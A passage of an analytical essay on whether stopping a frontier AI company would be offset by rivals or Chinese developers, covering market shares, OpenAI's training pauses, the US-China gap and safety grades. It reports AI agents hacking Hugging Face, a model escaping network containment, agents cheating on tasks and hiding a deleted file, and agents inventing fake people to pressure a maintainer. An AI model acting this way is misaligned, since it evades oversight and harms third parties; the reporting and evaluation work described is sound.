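| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of share after the week of the order, while Zhipu gained 6.7. MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same fortnight, although no government had suspended any of its models. The analysis concludes that Zhipu "ate" Anthropic's share, but a popular new model takes users from everybody, so Zhipu might have gained about as much if Fable 5 had stayed online.

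The daily figures also fit Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.2 better than they fit the order. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 50 billion tokens, slightly fewer than on an average day earlier in the month. Zhipu's traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens the next day, when developers could first use GLM-5.2 on the service. Some of that jump may still have come from Anthropic customers who had been waiting for a good enough substitute.

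The fall in Anthropic's share also depends on the week used as a baseline. The week of 9 June included Fable 5's launch, when curiosity probably raised Anthropic's traffic. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was only 1.5 percentage points lower by the end of June, and its traffic was about a fifth higher because OpenRouter itself was growing.

The suspension also did not visibly move customers from American to Chinese models. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open models had risen from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half. The rise was well under way by the week of the order, when the four most popular models on the service were all Chinese. The Chinese companies in the table had a combined share of 66.8% in the first week of June and 65.8% in the last. Zhipu's gain came while most of the other Chinese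 developers were losing share.

These small changes are somewhat uncertain. The zeros for Zhipu can't be right for the whole company, since its GLM-5.1 model had nearly 2% of total traffic in early June. The weekly figures apparently count only its newer model. The listed shares also add up to almost 100% in the first week but only 95% in the last.

OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market. OpenAI had less than 5% of OpenRouter's traffic despite having a billion active users and more than two million business customers, according to 中财网's *AI大模型密集发布 头部竞争升温利好产业链* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Shares of tokens also don't measure shares of spending, because token prices differ between models. A million output tokens from Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much as from DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

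### Why the test was an easy one for Anthropic

Customers who lost Fable 5 could use another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was presumably the easiest substitute for many of them. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, and the research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited because businesses had not had time to build the model into their work. If the government had withdrawn every Claude model after a year of use, far more customers would have had to switch to another company.

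OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American rival, was not free to exploit the gap either, because the government had also asked it to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, became generally available only on 9 July, after an official review, according to the newsletter writer codingwithroby. Fable 5 had been back for about a week by then.

Customers might switch faster the next time a company's service is interrupted. Suppliers of AI software used the episode to argue that businesses should keep a second company's model ready, and a business that does so can switch in minutes. If a protest campaign caused repeated interruptions, each one would give customers another reason to prepare for the next.

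### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one at a time as it secured them. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards good results.

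OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training during the two-week pause, but kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after the pause ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI had a second reason to go slowly, because its next model, Astra, looked capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company was delaying the model. Anthropic, meanwhile, insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But it soon disclosed that it had temporarily paused some training too (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*,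 2026).

Rivals kept releasing models between OpenAI's pause and Astra's launch. The list below draws on 中财网, the July contents of Willison's newsletter (2026), the blog Build Fast with AI (2026) and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| Late July | DeepSeek | V4-Flash-0731 |
| Late July | MiniMax | H3, which generates text, images, video and sound |
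| 30 August | DeepSeek | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Early September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, its third Flash model in six weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's rivals released models just as quickly before OpenAI stopped as they did afterwards. Between 8 and 16 July, SpaceX's AI division, Meta, Moonshot AI and OpenAI each released a major model. Companies spend months preparing a model, so those that appeared in late July were nearly finished when OpenAI stopped. Google even seemed to have paused updates to its larger Pro models while it released the Flash ones. These dates give no sign that OpenAI's rivals sped up, but they can't rule it out.

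A change would have been very hard to see in any case. Suppose OpenAI accounts for 30% of frontier progress, the illustrative figure used earlier. If it had stopped all its work for 14 days, the field would have lost between zero and 4.2 days of progress, depending on how much of the lost work rivals made up. Release dates move by weeks for many commercial reasons, so we couldn't use them to tell where in that range the true loss fell.

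### What Astra's launch implies

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. It said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that Astra cost the same as Fable 5 and 5.1 and scored higher than Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published. A company can evidently halt some of its most important training for two weeks and still have one of the best models a month later.

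If Astra was already ready on 7 August, OpenAI waited just under four weeks to release it. Anthropic may have kept first place for those weeks when it would otherwise have lost it, but OpenAI soon caught up. This counts against the hope that a short interruption will take a company out of the race. It also counts against the transfer objection, which requires that an interrupted company lose its place.

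The pause may still have slowed OpenAI, despite the launch. OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before July, and the large run that it held back until 28 August was for future versions. Any delay would therefore appear in later models, where it would be hard to separate from other influences on release dates. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also said that OpenAI's release pace had fallen behind its competitors', although only eight weeks separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

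The new safeguards may eventually slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. If that applied to all its research and OpenAI had no extra chips, monitoring would use two weeks' worth of computing every 12 weeks. The real figure is lower because OpenAI monitors only part of the work, but the monitoring continues indefinitely, unlike a pause. OpenAI also used computing to investigate the break-in, which experts told Fortune (2026) probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

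Astra's launch also bears on the strongest version of the replaceability objection, which says that stopping the leader can delay the first superintelligence only by the gap to the runner-up. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. Launch dates are a poor guide to what companies have internally, and one of the two may have been well ahead. But if the models were as close as their dates and prices suggest, this reasoning implies that closing either company would have delayed superintelligence very little.

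### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an experimental OpenAI model got past the limits on its internet access through a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

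OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not resume the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one instead. The pause lasted between six days, counting from the announcement, and 11 days, counting from the escape.

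Eleven days is too short for a competitor to plan, train and release a frontier model in response. At most, a rival could bring forward something nearly finished. To use the time, a rival would also have needed to know how long it had, and OpenAI had given no date for resuming. Protests at a company's door may be even less predictable, and so harder for competitors to plan around.

OpenAI's staff and computers kept working during the pause. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also held its annual developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, in the middle of the pause. Because the pause left no researchers out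 of work and no chips unused, it can't show whether rivals would have hired the researchers or rented the chips. A blockade that shut down a company's research might make some of both available, but it would have to last much longer than 11 days.

### Staff: OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI came closer than any other frontier developer has to losing its whole workforce. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and the mass departure never happened.

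This episode supports Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that closing OpenAI would not end its work. Microsoft already had the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there might have restarted within weeks. Few other companies could have offered as much, and a team that joined a competitor without those rights would have had to leave its models behind.

But the employees were only threatening to leave, and they did so to save their company. Some who signed would surely have hesitated over an actual contract. The threat also doesn't show that researchers are easy to poach in normal times, since Meta failed to recruit many of the OpenAI researchers it approached in 2025. People who turn down a rival's money while their company is healthy may leave together if they think it is about to collapse, but no blockade has come close to making employees think that.

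### Contracts: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost work with the US military in 2026 because it sought to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow "any lawful purpose". In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models for government work, according to Kahn. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but Semafor reported on 3 September that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its ban on Mythos.

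Other companies took up the military's business. By the start of September, the Pentagon had added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, where Google's Gemini was already available. Three million personnel could use them, according to Build Fast with AI.

That looks like nearly complete replacement, as one would expect when a customer excludes a supplier but still wants the work done. But these companies may not have won contracts that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. The Pentagon plainly wanted more than one supplier, so it could have added ChatGPT and Grok anyway, and the launch came about six months after Trump's order.

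The dispute also resembles the transfer objection, because Anthropic lost military business by insisting on restrictions and its competitors gained it. But the lead in frontier research did not move to them with that business. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 after losing the Pentagon's work.

### Chips: xAI's capacity and Anthropic

Direct competitors can also rent computing capacity to each other. xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX, voluntarily rented some of its capacity to Anthropic, though nobody had stopped either company from working.

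The deal makes it much more plausible that a data centre's owner would lease it to another developer if its tenant failed, since xAI was willing to supply even a competitor.

The deal's net contribution to frontier research depends on what xAI would have done with the chips. If they would have stood idle, Anthropic's extra work was a net gain for the field. If xAI would have trained Grok on them, Anthropic's progress partly replaced xAI's, as in Todd's chain of replacements. The same question would arise if a stopped company's chips went to a rival, except that those chips would certainly have been used for frontier work before the transfer.

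### How high the replacement rate is for each resource

For **customers**, r is probably close to 1 once they lose a service. Total use of AI on OpenRouter rose while Fable 5 was unavailable, and customers had many other models available, including Anthropic's. But no blockade so far has interrupted a service.

For **contracts**, r also looks close to 1 over several months, at least when a large buyer is determined to have the work done. A blockade would give a buyer less reason to change supplier, because the buyer would expect the company to resume work soon.

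For **staff**, r depends almost entirely on whether the company survives. It is near zero during a pause of a week or two, but could approach 1 in a collapse if one rich company were ready to hire everyone, as Microsoft was.

The same is true of chips, except that a company can rent them out without closing. OpenAI kept its chips during both pauses. If it had given them up permanently, others would probably have been using them within months, because every developer is short of computing power.

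The interruptions leave r unknown for **research progress**, which is what the protesters want to slow. The order against Anthropic did not stop its research, and OpenAI's pauses were too short and too partial to show an effect on rivals' release dates. If OpenAI accounted for 30% of frontier progress, stopping all its work for the full 25 days of both pauses would have delayed the field by only 7.5 days, even if nobody had made up any of the loss. Customers and contracts affect research only indirectly, by paying for future chips and salaries, so critics can't assume that rivals would replace lost research as fast as customers switch. Supporters of blockades can't use OpenAI's quick recovery to prove the opposite, because it shows how little a company loses in two weeks, whatever its rivals do.

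## Whether foreign developers would advance at the same pace

A blockade in San Francisco cannot stop a developer in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reported that he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent was talking about a pause by the whole country. When protesters block one company, the other American companies keep working. If they stopped OpenAI while Anthropic was two weeks behind it, the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one could shrink by two weeks at most.

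Anthropic argues the case about China more fully in an essay on two scenarios for 2028. It wants democracies to lead in AI because the leader can shape the rules that govern the technology. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models, and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". This differs from Bessent's claim because Anthropic thinks China's pace depends partly on what it can get from the United States, including American computing power. If so, what American companies did might affect how fast Chinese developers advanced.

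### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top-scoring model was always American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Epoch AI's 2026 scores can be used to express a difference in ability in months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored about 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind. This estimate is rough because the plausible range for Kimi's score ran from 148 to 159, which includes the 158 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later.

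The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, then estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

**1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a task whose difficulty equals the DeepSeek model's ability, that model would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

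DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. On a public set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. DeepSeek's mathematics score shows that a 3% difference on one test is compatible with an eight-month lag overall.

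The gap then seemed to narrow. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the parts of websites that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.

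Kimi K3 was much weaker at other tasks. It solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. British and American government testers found it significantly worse at cyberattacks than the newest leading models, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It also fell from third in one general ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

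Nathan Lambert's *Kimi K3*, in Interconnects, and Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* both put the overall gap at months rather than weeks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap might grow again.

| Who estimated it | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
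| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably about 6 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Future models | Up to 9 |

The trend is less clear than the table suggests, because the estimates use different methods. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Epoch AI's estimate was four months in May 2026, up from an earlier three. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to China's position.

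A month's lag may also represent more progress than it used to. Mowshowitz wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", because AI was improving faster. Everyone in the table compared publicly available models. OpenAI revealed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the best internal models could be wider, though Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

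### What Chinese developers get from American ones

The decision whether to slow down depends less on the present gap between American and Chinese developers than on how large that gap would be if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese developers' ability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. The larger the American part, the more an American slowdown would also slow China.

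Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute has described Chinese developers creating accounts with an American company, sending its model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. They can then train their own models to give similar answers, without having to work out how the American company taught its model to produce them.

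The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reported. Anthropic had tried to keep Chinese companies from using its models well before that accusation. In September 2025 it extended its ban on access from within China to cover majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony on its behalf.

American companies and officials have an interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success. But Mowshowitz, who works for neither, also thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled". The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weak at cyberattacks. That would make sense if filters on American models block many cyberattack requests, leaving less to copy.

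Chinese developers can also learn from American ones without copying their models' answers. Researchers publish their methods, and programmers share tools that anyone can use. A leading company's success also shows others which approach is worth funding. OpenAI demonstrated in September 2024 that a model could solve harder problems if it reasoned at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, before many American companies had released theirs. Lambert describes Kimi K3 as the work of a company good at scaling up known methods.

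Chinese developers have needed less computing than their American rivals to get similar results. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, nearly 16 times as many. Yet Kimi scored 145 to GPT-5's 150. Copying and skill could each account for some of the difference in computing. The investor Minevich (2026) argues in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that Chinese companies became efficient because export controls denied them the largest clusters of chips.

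A blockade would leave most of these routes open. People could still query the blocked company's models and read its published methods. A foreign developer six months behind would have six months of American progress left to learn from. It would begin to run out of material only as it caught up, and by then it could be learning from another American company.

### Two followers, one stoppage

Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American leader and both normally progress at the same rate. If chips limit the Chinese developer's progress, it continues at the same speed when the leader stops. A ten-day stoppage would then narrow the gap by ten days, and a six-month stoppage would close it.

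In testimony that supports this version, Chhabra called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. But the same shortage would prevent the Chinese developer from speeding up, because export controls would keep it from legally buying the advanced chips that an American company no longer needed after being stopped.

If a foreign developer got 60% of its progress from the leader and lost that part as soon as the leader stopped, it would advance at 40% of its previous pace. The 60% figure is invented to illustrate how much dependence matters.

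| | Limited by chips | Gets 60% of its progress from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the leader in a 10-day stoppage | 10 days | 4 days |
| Gain in a 6-month stoppage | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Time needed to draw level | 6 months | 15 months |

In the second case, the Chinese developer also loses six days of its own progress in every ten because of the stoppage. This lowers the replacement rate, possibly below zero. A real follower would probably fall between the two cases, like the one in Gan's example, which needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

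The result changes again if protesters stop only one of several American companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If the dependent developer learns equally from all three American companies and one is stopped, the dependent developer still makes 0.8 days' progress per day. In ten days, it gains eight days on the blocked company but falls two days further behind the other two. Blocking one company could therefore slightly widen America's lead over China, provided the other two were level with the blocked company and kept their pace.

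Nobody knows which kind of follower China's developers are, but there may soon be better evidence. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models further behind. If American companies block distillation and the gap grows, that would suggest that Chinese developers had relied on it heavily, though it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to export controls.

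### Whether China would choose to race

Bessent's claim is about what China would choose to do as well as what it could do. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and government services, rather than aim for AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations draws a similar contrast between this plan and America's bet on ever-larger models. A government with China's goals might give up less by agreeing to limits on superintelligence, because its factories and hospitals could keep using existing models. But companies that compete to build better models for factories may also bring AGI closer, even if Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for it.

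Chinese institutions expressed more concern about AI in late 2026. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

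The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger, but neither statement is a promise to slow down. Safety standards might affect how companies test their models but not how fast they build them.

In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about deepfakes, political rumours and threats to China's institutions and ideology, ABC News reported. He also named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Someone with those fears might welcome a treaty that restrained American companies, but might also want Chinese models to catch up with theirs as soon as possible.

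Chinese companies are behaving like competitors in a race. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that DeepSeek was trying in August to raise about $7.4 billion, and that in almost every month of 2026 the largest and most capable open-weight model had come from a Chinese developer. According to CAISI, Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January to about $65 billion in July. There also seems to be an illegal trade in restricted chips. PBS News reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in December that he now believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled.

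The sums are still small by American standards. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, nearly nine times what DeepSeek was seeking. Private investment is also better evidence of what companies want than of whether their government would choose a treaty over a race. Chinese leaders have called for both faster development and a global framework for governing AI.

Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's pause proposal makes an argument like Bessent's from a Chinese perspective. Its authors think no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that a pause agreed only between companies ignores how countries compete. They also doubt that inspectors could enforce a pause, because a company could train a model secretly in a private data centre, whereas missile silos are large and visible. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about spotting large data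 centres, though finding one wouldn't by itself show what its computers were doing. The Fudan authors add that AI might advance by several generations while governments negotiated.

They also note that the Trump administration had not supported Anthropic's proposal, and that its former AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of seeking government protection for its position. So a Chinese official could say, with about as much reason as Bessent, that the Americans won't pause. Each government's reluctance gives the other a reason to continue, as in an assurance game between players who don't trust each other.

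A meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping could have changed this. ABC News reported beforehand that Xi was expected in Washington in September 2026, but no agreement to slow AI seems to have followed. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were still considering how American companies could slow down if their government couldn't reach a deal with China.

### Catching up and overtaking

Even if Chinese developers never slowed down, a short stoppage in America would not put them ahead. If protesters somehow stopped every American developer for ten days, a six-month American lead would shrink from about 180 days to 170. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days at most. If the whole American industry had stopped for that long, its lead would still have been about five months.

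The danger would be greater if the gap were really only a couple of weeks, because a month-long halt could then give China the lead. But the halt would have to include every American company ahead of the best Chinese developer. Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth also suggests that a Chinese company that caught up might fall behind again once the American companies released their next models.

Eighteen ten-day halts across the American industry would use up a six-month lead, unless the companies made up some of the time in between. Shortening the lead could also do harm while the leader was still ahead, if it dropped precautions as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, shortening a 180-day lead by ten days would matter little, but shortening it by three months could matter a great deal.

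The objection is therefore much stronger against a long national pause than against any blockade so far. If the United States stopped frontier development for a year and China did not, a chip-limited follower would take the lead halfway through, while the follower that got 60% of its progress from America would still be more than a month behind when the year ended. That is why tilmanr and Schaeffer concentrate on distillation, which they think American companies could act against. If those companies could stop others from copying their models, they would have more time to slow down before a Chinese rival caught up, even without a treaty.

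## How much the companies differ in caution

The transfer objection holds only if the developer that takes the lead is clearly less careful than the one protesters slowed, and stays less careful once it leads. Outside graders and testers published a good deal of evidence on both points in 2026. They agree that some developers are far behind the best, but disagree about which company is best.

### Grades for nine companies

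The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release. Seven independent reviewers then graded nine companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is an average across the areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none.

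| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Zhipu | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about one step on this scale, such as from C+ to B−. Its lead over xAI is two full letter grades. If the grades measure caution, a blockade of Anthropic that helped OpenAI would do much less harm than one that helped xAI.

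Anthropic leads OpenAI mainly because of higher grades in areas such as governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. That grade matters more to the transfer objection than, say, a grade for protecting whistleblowers, because the objection is about the chance of a catastrophe. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three companies.

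The grades also partly measure openness. The institute relied mostly on published documents, plus survey answers from five of the companies, and it acknowledges that it couldn't verify what companies said or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive developer would score badly, which may have lowered DeepSeek's grade. Two of the indicators record whether a company did things that a careful company could decline to do: answer the institute's own survey, and endorse a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

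The reviewers included Stuart Russell, who testified at Kaufmyn's trial, and David Krueger, who spoke at her press conference. Those connections might help explain the low marks overall, but not why Anthropic came first.

### How often the models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

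The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
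| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's best and worst models in this table are 54.8 points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok. The two Google models came less than three months apart, and Google is very unlikely to have become nearly eight times as careful in that time, so one model's score is weak evidence of how cautious its maker is.

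Small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Each model's score is its average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. Grok must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to score 50.9%.

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while open-weight models from Zhipu and Moonshot AI were among the worst. These results match the Index on which companies are far behind, but they place OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, while the Index ranks Anthropic higher.

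### What the UK's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got different results in the summer. In its tests, a model has to hack into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could explain a gap of two or three points.

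METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested before, Forkast reported. About four months after Sol's general release, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. The tests differ too much to prove that OpenAI overtook Anthropic. But AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. If so, a developer could do better or worse from one model to the next.

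In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

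The tally of 17 to two exaggerates the difference, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Agents went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with Sol (3%). Even those runs weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

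Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic is the safer company. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected institutions, and decisions about who may use a model are arguably part of a developer's caution. But AISI is the sort of institution a developer would trust with the model, and the agents still reached members of the public.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Outsiders can check a company's claims only if it gives them access. In June the Index's reviewers praised OpenAI for the range of its outside testing, though OpenAI disclosed that its own staff were already using the model widely before the testers finished. One reviewer said Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

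After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running models. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

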